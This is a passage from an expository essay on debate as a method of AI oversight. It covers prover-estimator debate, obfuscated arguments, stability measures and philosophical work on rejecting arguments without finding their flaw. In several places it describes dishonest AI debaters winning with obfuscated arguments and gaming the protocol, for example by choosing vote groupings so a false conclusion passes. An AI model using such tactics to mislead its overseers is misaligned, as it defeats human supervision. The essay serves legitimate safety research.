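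One of the conditional probabilities in this second set of beliefs is badly wrong. If the first nine claims have come out true, these beliefs imply that the tenth must be the false one, so its conditional probability is 0 although it is in fact true. The 2025 definition counted an error as small only if every conditional probability was close to the truth, so an argument could qualify as stable without being protected against these beliefs. However, the prover could seldom exploit this error, because the 2025 rules let it continue only with figures that appeared in the random draw, and the first nine claims would all come out true in only one draw in ten.

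Under the corrected definition, the estimator makes a 10-point error on each claim and a 100-point error on the conclusion, so the argument has a ρ of 10. In general, q true claims joined by "and" have a ρ of q, so a conjunctive argument becomes less stable as it gets longer.

The correction also changed the theorem's bounds. The 2025 version set ρ at one half, so an error shrank as it moved up the tree, and guaranteed an honest prover roughly 1/n. With marginal probabilities, ρ can hardly fall below 1, because an estimator can always assign probability ε to all the subclaims being wrong at once, in which case the conclusion is usually wrong too. The bound on the estimator's size rose from a factor of 2^(2q) to 2^(3q), which is about a thousand times larger for ten subclaims.

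### Ten true claims at 90 per cent

A dishonest estimator can defeat a sound but delicate argument by claiming the same beliefs that let an honest one resist an obfuscated argument. Suppose the engineer's conclusion consists of ten main claims joined by "and", each main claim consists of ten leaves joined by "and", and all hundred leaves are true. Her opponent gives the conclusion a probability of 0, each main claim 90 per cent and each leaf 99 per cent. These figures are consistent with one another, because they would be correct if exactly one leaf were false and it was equally likely to be any of the hundred.

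The stakes double at each stage. The engineer earns nothing for her opening answer, which the estimator gave no chance, and nothing from either consistency check, because the estimator's figures agree at every level. At the leaf, the judge rules that the claim is true. The estimator was off by one point, so the engineer earns 0.01. An honest prover whose argument had a ρ of 2 would have been guaranteed at least 0.125.

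If one of the hundred leaves were false and nobody knew which, an honest estimator would give the same figures. The prover would gain 0.01 in the 99 debates out of 100 that ended at a true leaf and lose 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero. The prover thus averages 0.01 more with the engineer's true case than with the false one, and this difference appears only when a debate reaches the false leaf. Even after a hundred debates with randomly chosen leaves, there is a 37 per cent chance that none has reached it. For conjunctive arguments, the protocol is no better than Barnes and Christiano's random checks at distinguishing the two cases, and it resolves the uncertainty in the objector's favour in both.

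The engineer's argument has a ρ of 10, so the theorem would cover it if the stakes rose tenfold at each stage instead of doubling. But the opening reward would then be a thousandth of the final stake, or a ten-millionth with six levels. The margin η has to be smaller than the guaranteed payoff, and the estimator's size grows with 1/η². Designers can therefore admit more delicate arguments only by accepting weaker training signals and much larger estimators.

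### Choosing to reject some true answers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the protocol errs on the side of safety, because it requires stability for completeness but not for soundness. However a dishonest prover divides its claim, even into an unstable argument whose subclaims neither side can answer, a suitable estimator will keep the prover's average payoff low. An honest prover with no stable argument fails to earn the reward for a true answer, but this does not help a false answer succeed. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore describe stability as a requirement for the protocol's usefulness rather than its safety.

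Developers should also be able to see the loss. An honest prover with stable arguments that it can answer is guaranteed a known minimum payoff. If its average payoff stays below that minimum after training, developers know the guarantee does not apply and can decline to rely on the prover's answers. They would get no such warning if an obfuscated argument won under ordinary recursion. A high payoff is less informative, because a prover may also score well against a badly trained estimator. The theorem rules this out only when the estimator is as good as the one in the proof, which nobody knows how to construct.

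In the software example, the rules would push the coder to supply better evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the coder could provide enough tests for the program to remain convincing even if the reviewer doubts any one of them. A coder that has written a program full of faults it cannot find would struggle to do this, because the reviewer could assign low probabilities to its claims and the coder would not know which of those probabilities to dispute.

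The safety claim needs a qualification when a prover makes an argument stable by taking a majority vote over many pieces of evidence. The vote is trustworthy only if the pieces are sufficiently independent. The protocol does not check this, so the judge needs some other reason to believe it.

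## The view that most sound cases can be put in a robust form

Prover-estimator debate rejects a true answer if the prover has no stable argument for it. How much this matters depends on how often honest debaters lack such an argument. On a hopeful view, they rarely do, because almost anything a debater knows can be supported by a fairly short argument that draws on independent evidence and still holds when a few of its parts fail. On this view, the engineer made a mistake when she rewrote her separate reasons as a chain, because they were already in a safer form.

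Brown-Cohen and Irving made a weaker claim. They wrote in 2025 that they had found one route to stability but had not settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Other work already depends on the answer. In *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a structured argument that an AI system is safe to use. Their sketch relies on this protocol, and they flag its stability requirement.

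### Thirty studies of a drug

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with the example of a drug that two thirds of the studies favour. If a majority vote among the studies decides whether the drug works, the argument has a ρ of 4, which means that small errors in the probabilities of its parts can cause an error at most four times as large in the conclusion.

If twenty of thirty studies favour the drug, the majority disappears when five of those twenty turn out not to favour it, since that leaves fifteen on each side. A dishonest estimator can sort the twenty favourable studies into four sets of five and give each set a 5 per cent chance of being the only wrong one. Each favourable study then has a 95 per cent chance of being right, but the conclusion has only an 80 per cent chance. If the conclusion needed all twenty studies to be right, the same 5-point errors could bring its probability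 down to zero.

The smallest ρ that an argument can have equals a quantity from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of answers that reverses the conclusion if someone reverses all of them together. *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2018) defines ordinary block sensitivity as the largest number of sensitive blocks that have no answer in common. The fractional version gives each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more, and asks for the largest possible total:

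maximise Σ w_B, where for each answer i the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.

In a debate, w_B × ε is the probability the estimator assigns to B being exactly the set of wrong answers. The limit on each answer keeps the estimator within ε of the truth on every subclaim. Its error on the conclusion is the total multiplied by ε.

Fractional weights make a difference in a majority vote among three true claims. Any two of the claims form a sensitive block, but any two such blocks overlap, so ordinary block sensitivity is 1. If each of the three pairs gets a weight of one half, no claim exceeds its limit and the total is 1.5.

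A second calculation confirms that the estimator cannot do better. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) explains that one can instead put weights on the answers and find the smallest total weight that gives every sensitive block at least 1. A weight of one half on each of the three claims is enough, and the total is again 1.5. The two calculations always agree, a result that *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) credits to Tal's 2013 work.

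For a vote among many studies, ρ is roughly p/(p − ½), where p is the share of studies that favour the conclusion.

| Share of studies in favour | ρ |
|---|---|
| all | 2 |
| 90% | 2.25 |
| two thirds | 4 |
| 60% | 6 |
| 55% | 11 |
| 51% | 51 |

More studies make the argument more stable only if they widen the margin. By this measure, three thousand studies that split 51 to 49 are as fragile as a chain of 51 claims.

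### The same nine claims under two rules

The engineer could reduce her case to nine true claims, which form the leaves of a two-level tree. The conclusion rests on three main claims, and each main claim rests on three leaves. If the final stake is 1, an honest prover can count on a payoff of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels.

| Arrangement | ρ | Payoff the prover can count on | q·2^(3q) |
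|---|---|---|---|
| "And", groups of three | 3 | 1/27, or 0.04 | 1,536 |
| Majority, groups of three | 1.5 | 0.30 | 1,536 |
| Majority, one false claim in each group of three | 2 | 1/8, or 0.13 | 1,536 |
| One majority vote among all nine | 1.8 | 0.31 | 1.2 billion |

Changing the rule from "and" to majority raises the payoff eightfold and allows for some mistakes. If one claim in each group is false, the "and" conclusion is false, but the majority conclusion is still true. The majority conclusion is less stable than it would be if every claim were true, because reversing either of the two remaining true claims in a group changes that group's result.

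A single vote among all nine claims gives the prover a slightly higher reward than the grouped version. But the size of the estimator in the proof includes the factor q·2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in one division. Grouping makes this estimator about 200,000 times smaller, even allowing for the extra level. A cumulative case can therefore be stable and still have too many claims in one division for the protocol, so the prover has to group them.

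However, grouping can change the outcome of the vote. A single vote among nine claims fails only if at least five fail, while the grouped vote can fail after four, if two are in one group and two in another. The grouped vote can also pass with only four true claims, if two groups have two each, even if everything in the third group is false. Political parties can win most districts with a minority of votes in the same way. With four levels of groups of three, 16 true leaves out of 81 can be enough, and with thirteen levels, about one leaf in 195.

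A dishonest prover that could choose the groups could exploit this. The soundness proof does not rule this out, because it assumes that applying the rule to the true answers to the subclaims gives the true answer to the claim. To prevent this, the groups would have to follow some natural division of the subject, such as the design, the tests and the record of similar systems, or someone other than the prover would have to choose them.

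Depth also reduces what an honest prover can count on. A tree with thirteen levels of three-claim groups has about 1.6 million leaves. If all the claims are true, the prover can count on about 1/292 under majority voting and about 1/4.8 million under "and". If every group contains one wrong answer, the guarantee under majority voting falls to 1/16,384. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes wrote that stability and compactness trade off, and that what matters is how fast exploring the tree yields evidence about which debater is dishonest.

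### Proofs that need every step

A derivation cannot be recast as a majority vote, because a proof with even one wrong step out of 50 does not establish its conclusion. Barnes pointed out that the 2025 definition of stability excluded all derivations, since it required the error in a conclusion to be smaller than the largest error among its parts. The corrected definition includes them, but a derivation with fifty steps in one division has a ρ of 50.

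Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could settle mathematical claims with formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer program checks every step, and use probability estimates only for empirical claims. A checked proof would then count as a single step, however long it was. For the payment system, a formal proof might show that no customer pays twice if the network delivers every message in order. The debaters would then argue only about whether the network does so, using evidence such as tests and past records.

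The judge would still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the engineer says it means. The method also helps only if the mathematics can be separated from the rest of the case. In the iceberg puzzles, the algebra was easy and the doubtful steps were claims about which forces act on what.

One can also make a proof robust artificially. A standard technique encodes a long table of answers as a polynomial over a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements), so that changing one entry changes the polynomial's value at most points. Checking a few random points would then expose a single hidden error. Irving mentioned this in his reply to Barnes as a "silly" way to satisfy the stability requirement. Each value of the polynomial can depend on the whole table, so a prover that can answer the original questions may have no way of computing it. The theorem avoids this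 problem by requiring that the prover can answer every subclaim, which also limits how freely an honest debater can rearrange its case.

### Nine newspapers and one source

According to a theorem in the 2025 preprint, the prover can construct a stable version of an argument by taking majority votes if each judgement in the argument has enough independent evidence behind it. For instance, if three independent pieces of evidence each have a 90 per cent chance of being right, a majority of them is right 97 per cent of the time. The method goes back to John von Neumann's work in the 1950s on building reliable machines from unreliable parts.

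The corrected paper no longer contains this theorem. Under the new definition, the estimator may claim that errors occur together, and the three pieces of evidence then guarantee only 85 per cent. This definition is harder to meet, but an argument that meets it protects an honest prover even if the estimator invents links between the parts. With such an argument, the engineer would still get her payoff if her opponent said that her reasons might all fail at once.

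This covers only doubts about whether the subclaims are true. Suppose nine newspapers report that a bridge has closed, but all nine copied the story from one news agency, and the agency was wrong. The prover's subclaims are that the first newspaper reported the closure, that the second did, and so on. All nine are true, so the estimator has no reason to doubt any of them, but the majority rule gives the wrong answer because it counts one source nine times.

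The judge could require the prover to show that the nine reports are independent, but they form 36 pairs, and every pair has to be independent. Adding these 36 claims to the vote raises ρ from 1.8 to 37.8, which turns the cumulative case into a chain. Requiring only most pairs to be independent would not work, because if five of the newspapers shared a source, 26 of the 36 pairs would still be independent, but one mistake by that source could decide the vote.

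Grouping by source takes less work. The prover could put the newspapers in one group, the police notices in a second and the traffic cameras in a third, and take a majority of the three groups. Only three pairs of groups have to be independent, and ρ is 4.5. It doesn't matter much if the newspapers copied each other, because together they count as one vote. The engineer could do the same with reasons that depend on one traffic forecast. Suppose four of her nine reasons depend on it. If she puts three of them in one group and one in another, the conclusion still holds when the forecast fails, but if she puts two in each of two groups, it doesn't.

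Sorting evidence by source requires knowing where it came from. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim can accurately say whether they are independent. They treat this as a question for experiment, along with the question of when debaters can find independent evidence at all.

### When the weighing is itself in dispute

The engineer's ten reasons are more robust if the rule gives a probability instead of counting votes. *Separating QMA from the QCMA Hierarchy via a Switching Lemma for Polynomials* (2026) uses a version of fractional block sensitivity for rules whose result can be any number from 0 to 1, in which each block counts in proportion to how far it moves the result. By this measure, the earlier calculation, in which the ten reasons raised the probability that the design was sound from 5 per cent to 98 per cent, has a sensitivity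 of about 1.02.

Suppose an estimator gives each of the ten reasons a 90 per cent chance of holding, and a reason that fails leaves the odds unchanged. If the failures are independent, the conclusion has a probability of about 95 per cent. In the worst case, where eight reasons tend to fail together, the probability is still 88 per cent. With ten claims joined by "and", the corresponding figures were 35 per cent and zero. But the theorem about prover-estimator debate covers only yes-or-no rules, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol lacks the Bayesian structure of some other oversight proposals.

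Abductive arguments can also be very stable once everyone accepts the rule. In the example of the payment system with five faults, a wrong clock was 156 times as probable as five separate coincidences. The honest prover could make one subclaim for each fault, saying that a wrong clock would often cause it. If k of these subclaims are true and the other faults have their own causes, the clock explanation is 5^k/20 times as probable as its rival. It is therefore more probable as long as at least two of the five subclaims are true. An opponent has to reverse four of them to change the conclusion, so ρ is 5/4, lower than for a majority vote among three claims.

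The prover has to word the subclaims carefully. If each were about which explanation better accounts for a single fault, the rival would win all five. Most of the argument is now in the rule, which includes how common wrong clocks are, how often they cause each fault and how likely the coincidences are. The rule also assumes that there are only two explanations. Suppose a faulty software update was as likely beforehand as a wrong clock and would cause each fault 90 per cent of the time. Given the five faults, it would be about 19 times as probable as the wrong clock, although all five of the prover's subclaims would still be true.

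Barnes and Christiano had encountered a similar problem in their experiments, where a dishonest debater could make several correct claims that were misleading together. The honest debater had to dispute a single claim, but each one was correct. Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round, asking which answer was better given all the questions and answers in that round. A debater could continue the debate on that question and explain why the claims were misleading together.

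Sometimes this further question can be divided. The prover might defend the figure for wrong clocks with maintenance records. But in Wellman's case of the tactless man with real integrity, the question is the whole dispute, and the judge has to weigh everything at once. That may be reasonable for a handful of familiar considerations, since people do it every day. But for the payment system, the judge lacks the expertise to know how much a simple core makes up for an untried supplier. If each group of three claims had to include the weighing as a fourth that must be true, ρ would rise from 1.5 to 2.5, and the payoff for two levels would fall from 0.30 to 0.06. The honest prover would also have to be able to answer the question of how to weigh the claims.

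### A word in an unknown language

Trained judgement may not divide into parts that can be grouped. Barnes discussed the hope that debaters usually have a compact, stable argument, but said that counterexamples seemed easy to find. She cited Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, in which a language model learns from large amounts of text in English and in Klingon, the invented language from *Star Trek*, but from no translations. It becomes fluent in both, so in some sense it has probably learned what Klingon words mean. Nobody who speaks both languages is available to check.

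In a debate about the word "qapla", one side says that it means a great success and the other says a minor one. The debaters could cite passages that contain the word, but each would favour one reading only slightly. Suppose there are 729 passages, and each independently has a 55 per cent chance of fitting the correct reading better. A single majority vote across all of them picks the correct reading 99.7 per cent of the time, but it has a ρ of about 11 and is far too wide for the protocol. Majority votes in groups of three, repeated over six levels, are narrow enough, but they pick the correct reading only about 92 per cent of the time, because small groups lose much of the information in weak evidence.

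Real passages would be worse than this. To say what "qapla" means in a sentence, the debaters have to agree on the other words in it, which may be just as hard to translate, so their readings of the passages are not independent. The model also may not remember the passages, just as a person who speaks Spanish and English well cannot list the conversations that taught them what a word means. The model would then fail the requirement that the prover can answer its own subclaims, even if the data contained a stable argument.

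Barnes allowed that such cases may be relatively rare. Translation is an extreme case, because the judge doesn't know one of the languages and nobody can test the result. The judge in the engineer example can at least understand a report that the system handled last year's busiest day. But as models learn more from data that no person has studied, more of what they learn could resemble the Klingon case.

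### How often a stable argument exists

Barnes praised the 2025 paper for formalising the problem well enough to prove things about it, but she did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Irving agreed. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, asked her why and suggested that she might already have thought of obfuscation as a problem only for completeness. If so, he said, the result might still be new to most people who knew about the problem.

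Barnes replied that she had always seen it that way. Her original question with Christiano was how to tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and anyone can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She thinks the new protocol does not solve the examples in the original post. The low payoffs for conjunctive arguments support this view.

She was less sure that the honest debaters in those examples had to rely on chains. She thought it plausible that they had used the wrong tactics and could have made more stable arguments by drawing on more independent lines of evidence. In the debate about the two pipes, for example, the honest side might have combined the perpetual motion argument with an analysis of the forces and the result of a kitchen experiment. Her suggestion weakens the physics debates as evidence that stable arguments are scarce, but it doesn't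 show that they are common, because nobody went back and wrote the better versions.

Barnes also described a different hope, for a protocol that could recognise when debaters would easily find the faulty branch if there were one. A judge could then trust some long, unstable arguments, because their structure matches that of the debaters' own understanding. Such a protocol would not help with the Klingon word if the model had no argument that a person could understand.

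Pfau considered it a priority to find out how often stable arguments exist. He expected language models to keep generalizing, imperfectly but usably, from checkable tasks to looser questions, such as which experiment to run next. The practical value of debate would then depend on how much effort it takes to make the answers to those looser questions more reliable. If stable arguments are hard to find for these questions, debate may add little where people most need it.

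He proposed a test using "proof advice" questions. A typical question is whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. Both debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge cannot. The dishonest debater may present a different, correct proof of X, so checking its steps would not expose the lie. The honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook would probably use, which requires a sense of what makes a proof natural or clear.

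For example, the theorem might be that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid's proof multiplies some primes together and adds one, while other correct proofs use infinite series or special sequences of numbers. An honest debater who has seen Euclid's proof could say that it is shorter, needs less preparation and suits a first course. But these three reasons may all come from the proof's simplicity. Pfau himself said that it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a case.

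The test is useful because the experimenters know the answer, while the judge has to rely on the kind of taste a research adviser uses. If honest debaters won nearly all such debates, the hopeful view would gain support on questions where it now has little. A poor result would be harder to interpret, since a better debater might have found a stable argument that these debaters missed.

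## The view that an argument can be rejected as a whole

The reviewer of the broken program is sure that the coder's argument contains an error but cannot say where. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator expresses this kind of doubt as probabilities. People also reject arguments without locating the error or assigning probabilities, and philosophers disagree about when they have good reason to do so.

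A trick proof that 1 = 0 is an easy case. Let a and b be equal numbers other than zero. Then a² = ab, and subtracting b² from both sides gives a² − b² = ab − b². Factoring turns this into (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b). Cancelling a − b leaves a + b = b, which means that 2b = b. Dividing by b gives 2 = 1, and so 1 = 0. A pupil who can't find the mistake still knows that there is one. (Cancelling a − b divides both sides by zero.)

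In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), Fantl calls an argument "apparently flawless" for someone who finds every step compelling and has at most a vague hunch about what is wrong. He defines exposing a flaw as explaining why the argument fails to support its conclusion, and knowing that the conclusion is false is not enough to do that. The pupil therefore rejects the proof without exposing a flaw in it. Fantl argues that people can also keep their knowledge this way on controversial matters in science, history and politics.

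### Moore's hands

Philosophical sceptics argue that nobody can know there is a world outside the mind, for instance because a vivid enough dream would seem just the same. The English philosopher G. E. Moore replied by pointing to one hand and then the other, and concluded that an external world exists. This looks too easy as a proof, but Kelly, in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision* (2005), draws attention to another reading, in which Moore is only defending himself. The sceptic has to persuade him, and Moore answers that the sceptic's premises are less certain than the claim that he has hands.

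David Lewis used the term "Moorean fact" for something people know better than they know the premises of any philosophical argument against it. David Armstrong's example was that things move. Zeno argued that they cannot, since a runner must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on without end. Armstrong accepted that philosophers may not have fully understood Zeno's arguments even after 2,500 years, but thought that nobody should conclude from them that nothing moves.

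Kelly asks how this differs from stubbornness. When someone searches an argument carefully and finds no flaw, the explanation may be that there is none, or that the searcher lacks the information or skill to find the flaw. Kelly proposes that the searcher should decide which explanation is better, and change their mind only if it is the first. He thinks a hidden flaw will always be the better explanation when an argument goes against a Moorean fact. He says that if this is dogmatism, it is an unusually modest kind, because it rests on the weight people give to their own limitations.

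Kelly sympathizes with Moore, but he concedes that it is not easy to see how this position differs from plain dogmatism. The view he explores protects Moorean facts only from philosophical arguments, so experience or a scientific discovery could still overturn them.

Other philosophers think even this goes too far. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* rejects both the idea that common sense is more plausible than philosophical claims and Kelly's view that judgements about particular cases should prevail over conflicting general principles. In *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, Pickavance (2011) argues that Kelly's critique of scepticism fails. He starts from an old puzzle. Picking out what one knows seems to require a test for knowledge, but checking the test seems to require examples of knowledge.

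An AI debater doesn't need to win the argument about scepticism, but it is rarely as certain of its claims as a person is of having a hand. It has the ordinary confidence of an expert, which might be 95 per cent.

### When failing to find a flaw counts against you

Fantl's test for such cases is how surprising it would be for a misleading argument, one with a false conclusion, to look flawless. If M means that the argument is misleading and AF that it is apparently flawless, Bayes' rule gives

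P(M | AF) = P(M) × P(AF | M) / P(AF).

If misleading arguments look flawless as often as arguments in general do, the fraction equals 1 and finding no flaw changes nothing.

Suppose the reviewer is 95 per cent sure that the program will fail, and therefore that the coder's argument is misleading, and that an argument that was not misleading would look flawless to the reviewer 90 per cent of the time. If the reviewer searches for a flaw and finds none, the effect on their confidence depends on how good they are at finding flaws in arguments of this kind.

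| Chance that a misleading argument would look flawless to the reviewer | Reviewer's confidence that the argument is misleading, after finding no flaw |
|---|---|
| 80% | 94% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 20% | 81% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 17% |

Fantl concludes that amateurs can often keep their knowledge where experts would lose it. Someone who knows little statistics should not be surprised if a misleading statistical argument convinces them. Learning the facts in the argument is not enough to prevent this, because they also need to know what relevant facts or methods it leaves out. Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur makes it easier to keep knowledge while dismissing counterarguments. At the least, an amateur who hears that experts have also looked for a flaw and found none has new evidence, and can no longer attribute their own failure to find one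 to inexperience.

Against an obfuscated argument, the honest debater is near the top of the table, although its expertise would seem to place it near the bottom. Its place depends on whether that expertise helps with the particular argument. In the debate about the two pipes, Barnes's knowledge of energy did not help her with an argument about pressure. The honest debater can be right to stay confident even if it fails to find the flaw.

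### An error somewhere in the book

David Makinson described a related puzzle in *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965). An author has checked every statement in her book and believes each one. In the preface she writes that the book no doubt contains mistakes, since all her earlier books did. Her beliefs cannot all be true, but each seems reasonable.

The conflict disappears if she thinks in probabilities. If the book has 500 statements and she is independently 99 per cent sure of each, the chance that they are all true is less than 1 per cent. She is therefore right to believe each statement while expecting an error somewhere in the book.

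The preface is a weak model for the reviewer's objection, because the author's doubt applies to every long book, good or bad. The engineer's sound argument has many steps too, so her opponent could raise the same doubt about it. The reviewer of the broken program also has evidence against the conclusion from outside the argument.

Suppose an argument has fifty steps, each independently 99.9 per cent likely to be true, and its conclusion is true only if they all are. On the steps alone, the conclusion is 95 per cent likely. The honest debater then considers outside evidence that is a thousand times more likely if the conclusion is false than if it is true, such as the fact that the conclusion would allow a perpetual motion machine. This evidence lowers the probability of the conclusion to about 2 per cent. The honest debater is now 98 per cent sure that some step is false, even though each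 particular step is still 98 per cent likely to be true.

This debater is therefore justified in saying, "I cannot say which step is wrong, but one is." If the outside evidence were weaker, and only ten times more likely if the conclusion were false than if it were true, the argument would still be about 66 per cent likely to be sound, and the debater would have to accept it as probably right.

### The charge of dogmatism

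A puzzle that Gilbert Harman published in 1973 and credited to Saul Kripke shows where this reasoning can lead. If someone knows that a claim is true, then any evidence against it must be misleading. They can work this out in advance, so it seems that they may ignore all such evidence. Harman answered that new evidence can destroy knowledge, and the person then has no right to ignore it.

Fantl accepts that people should not lower their confidence because of an argument they know to be misleading. He also accepts that apparently flawless arguments sometimes destroy knowledge, and his position does not require any belief to be safe from every possible argument. But his test protects false beliefs just as well as true ones, and it protects them more when the person is worse at judging the arguments against them. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of a falsehood, and bad at judging those arguments,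 drops only to 94 per cent after reading a sound refutation.

One reader of Barnes and Christiano's post thought most real disagreements are like this. The reader wrote that false beliefs come in sets, and that each belief in a set gives people a reason to dismiss objections to the others. Two people with different worldviews would then never agree on whether each step in a proof is valid.

Fantl's defence requires the believer to have enough support for the belief to begin with. He discusses a case of Ballantyne's in which someone formed careful views on economics fifteen years ago and now finds hundreds of articles on the subject that they have not read. Ballantyne thinks it is rarely rational to stay confident in such cases. Fantl is more optimistic, but both think it depends on the strength of the original evidence. An unspecific objection is only as good as the reasons behind it, which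 come from outside the argument being rejected.

### The same words before a judge

A judge usually can't see those reasons. The honest reviewer may have excellent grounds for saying there is an error somewhere, but the engineer's dishonest opponent can make the same claim.

The judge is also an amateur in Fantl's sense. For Fantl, an argument that relies on methods a person cannot evaluate does not, by itself, put that person in a position to know its conclusion. Someone who already has good grounds for a belief can therefore keep it when faced with such an argument. But by the same rule, a judge with no view on the payment system learns almost nothing from either debater's argument. Fantl's remedy for readers is to present the opposing case so thoroughly that they acquire the skills to assess it, which in a debate would mean teaching the judge engineering.

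It might be enough, though, for the judge to know how likely the opponent was to find a flaw if there were one, without assessing the argument directly. Suppose the judge starts out 50 per cent confident that the argument is sound, and the opponent searches it and finds no flaw. If the opponent would have found a real flaw 95 per cent of the time, the argument is now 95 per cent likely to be sound. If the opponent would have found it only 5 per cent of the time, the figure is 51 per cent. The judge hears the same thing from the opponent in both cases, so the debaters have to argue about the opponent's ability to find flaws instead of the argument.

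### A lemma and a list of intervals

The RSA-2048 example shows how large the difference can be. The honest debater says that the number is composite because it fails a test that every prime passes. For an odd prime p, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1, and the proof has four steps:

1. Divide each of the numbers 2×1, 2×2, up to 2×(p−1) by p. No two leave the same remainder, and none leaves 0.
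2. The remainders are therefore the numbers from 1 to p−1 in some order. For p = 7 they are 2, 4, 6, 1, 3 and 5.
3. So 2^(p−1) × (1 × 2 × … × (p−1)) leaves the same remainder as 1 × 2 × … × (p−1).
4. Since p is prime, it does not divide 1 × 2 × … × (p−1). Cancelling that product shows that 2^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1.

A mathematician can assess each step in moments and would probably notice a mistake. If the honest debater had forgotten to require that p be prime, the mathematician could try p = 9. The first three steps still work, but 1 × 2 × … × 8 is 40,320, a multiple of 9, so step 4 amounts to dividing by zero. The conclusion is also false for p = 9, since 2^8 is 256, which leaves a remainder of 4 rather than 1 when divided by 9.

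Errors in the calculation for RSA-2048 are also easy to find. The calculation takes about 2,000 squarings of numbers with up to 617 digits, and both debaters can do them all. If they disagree about the final remainder, they can compare their figures halfway through, then halfway through the half where they first disagree, and so on. After about eleven comparisons, they find the first squaring they disagree on, which the judge can check with a computer.

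The dishonest debater's list of intervals that supposedly contain no factor can't be checked in this way. Testing the claims on smaller numbers doesn't help, because what happens with 91 is not evidence about RSA-2048. Even someone who has studied number theory for decades can't tell a true claim about an interval from a false one by looking at it. If the smaller prime factor is in one of 1,000 equally likely intervals, an opponent who names one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If the opponent names the wrong one, the judge's confidence in the list rises only from 50 per cent to 50.03 per cent.

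Barnes and Christiano thought that people could learn to spot and forbid dishonest arguments of this kind. But the example favors the honest side because its proof is short. A reader of their post asked why the judge could not verify every step of the honest proof, and the judge probably could. The contrast would matter more for a proof of 10,000 lemmas, each of which a mathematician could assess at a glance.

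Barnes had this contrast in mind when she hoped in 2025 for a protocol that could recognise scrutable arguments. Debaters who understand mathematics have high-level concepts that let them quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right. She saw this as the difference, apart from length, between the primality proof and the list of intervals.

Such a protocol would help a model that has a scrutable argument but can't convince the judge that the argument is scrutable. It would not help an engineer who has no step-by-step case she could reliably check herself.

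### Debating the character of an argument

A commenter on the 2020 post suggested that the honest debater should respond to an obfuscated argument by starting a new debate about whether it is obfuscated. The reviewer would claim that any flaw in the coder's argument would be very hard to find, rather than dispute a particular step.

The commenter had noticed that in Barnes and Christiano's tree about a ball attached to a pole, the honest debater doubted each component equally, just as someone who knew only that the conclusion was false would have done. The honest debater's knowledge of physics therefore didn't help it locate the error, which is a sign that the argument was inscrutable to it. But an opponent who is bluffing about a sound argument can also spread its doubt evenly, so the judge can't rely on this sign alone.

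Barnes agreed that the new debate was the obvious next step, but she worried that the honest debater's reasons would be hard to defend. A physicist might say that they have solved many problems and that this approach feels likely to get messy, while another feels cleaner. The judge has not solved those problems and cannot check the feeling.

The coder can also defend itself in this second debate by denying that its argument is obfuscated and dividing the denial into subclaims, such as that the cache is a natural place to start and that other engineers divide programs in the same way. Each subclaim may be as hard to assess as the original modules. If the reviewer cannot say which subclaim is wrong, it has the same problem as in the first debate.

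General rules would avoid a new dispute over each argument. Barnes told Filan that monitors could watch debates for anything that looked fishy, and that the rules could forbid certain styles of argument, such as political rhetoric. Fantl considers a similar rule for ordinary readers: distrust an argument if others with the same kind of content have turned out to be misleading. He hopes some restricted version can work, but worries that the rule rejects too much. Many convincing scientific arguments have also turned out to be wrong, and few people want to dismiss today's science for that reason. A ban on long chains of subclaims in debates would also reject too much.

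### Letting the honest side say what it believes

Barnes and Christiano's rules include two devices that help an honest debater who has trouble naming the false step. One, conditioning, lets a debater's answer to one question depend on the answer to another.

Suppose the dishonest debater argues that claims A and B are true and together refute the honest answer. The honest debater is sure that one of them is false but doesn't know which. If it could only give each claim a separate probability of 50 per cent, the judge might treat them as independent and conclude that there is a 25 per cent chance that both are true. Under the rule, a debater answering its opponent's questions assumes that the opponent's earlier answers are correct. The honest debater can therefore say that A is 50 per cent likely to be true, and that if A is true, B is certainly false.

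The difference grows with the number of claims. If the reviewer gave each of the program's forty modules an independent 97.5 per cent chance of working, the program would have a 36 per cent chance. If the reviewer instead judges each module on the assumption that all the earlier ones work, the first has a 97.5 per cent chance and the second 97.4 per cent. The chances keep falling, to 50 per cent for the thirty-ninth module and zero for the fortieth. Their product is zero, which matches the reviewer's belief that the program does not work.

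In the RSA-2048 example, the honest debater doesn't know whether the number has a prime factor below X. Conditioning lets it claim instead that if there is none below X, there must be one above, because the number is composite. A debate about that claim is a debate about the primality test, which the honest debater can defend.

The reviewer has no such test. If the debate continues on module 40, the reviewer has to show that module 40 fails if the other thirty-nine work. When the fault is in module 7, that condition is false, and inspecting module 40 will show only that it works. The judge could leave the reviewer's answer unscored unless the condition holds, but would have to check the other thirty-nine modules to find out. Otherwise the reviewer has to argue directly that the whole program cannot work, which it knows only from having seen thousands of similar programs. Conditioning lets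 the honest side state its belief without contradicting itself, but does not give the judge a reason to share that belief.

### Making the dishonest side commit

The other device is cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy of its opponent. Barnes first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need. This did not work because nobody can list all the claims that a hostile questioner might force them to make. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, and she suggested questioning a version of the debater that did not know what had happened since it was saved.

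A statement then means whatever its author would have said it meant immediately after making it. This matters when the dishonest debater makes an ambiguous claim X, such as one about "the iceberg", and argues that X implies that debater's answer.

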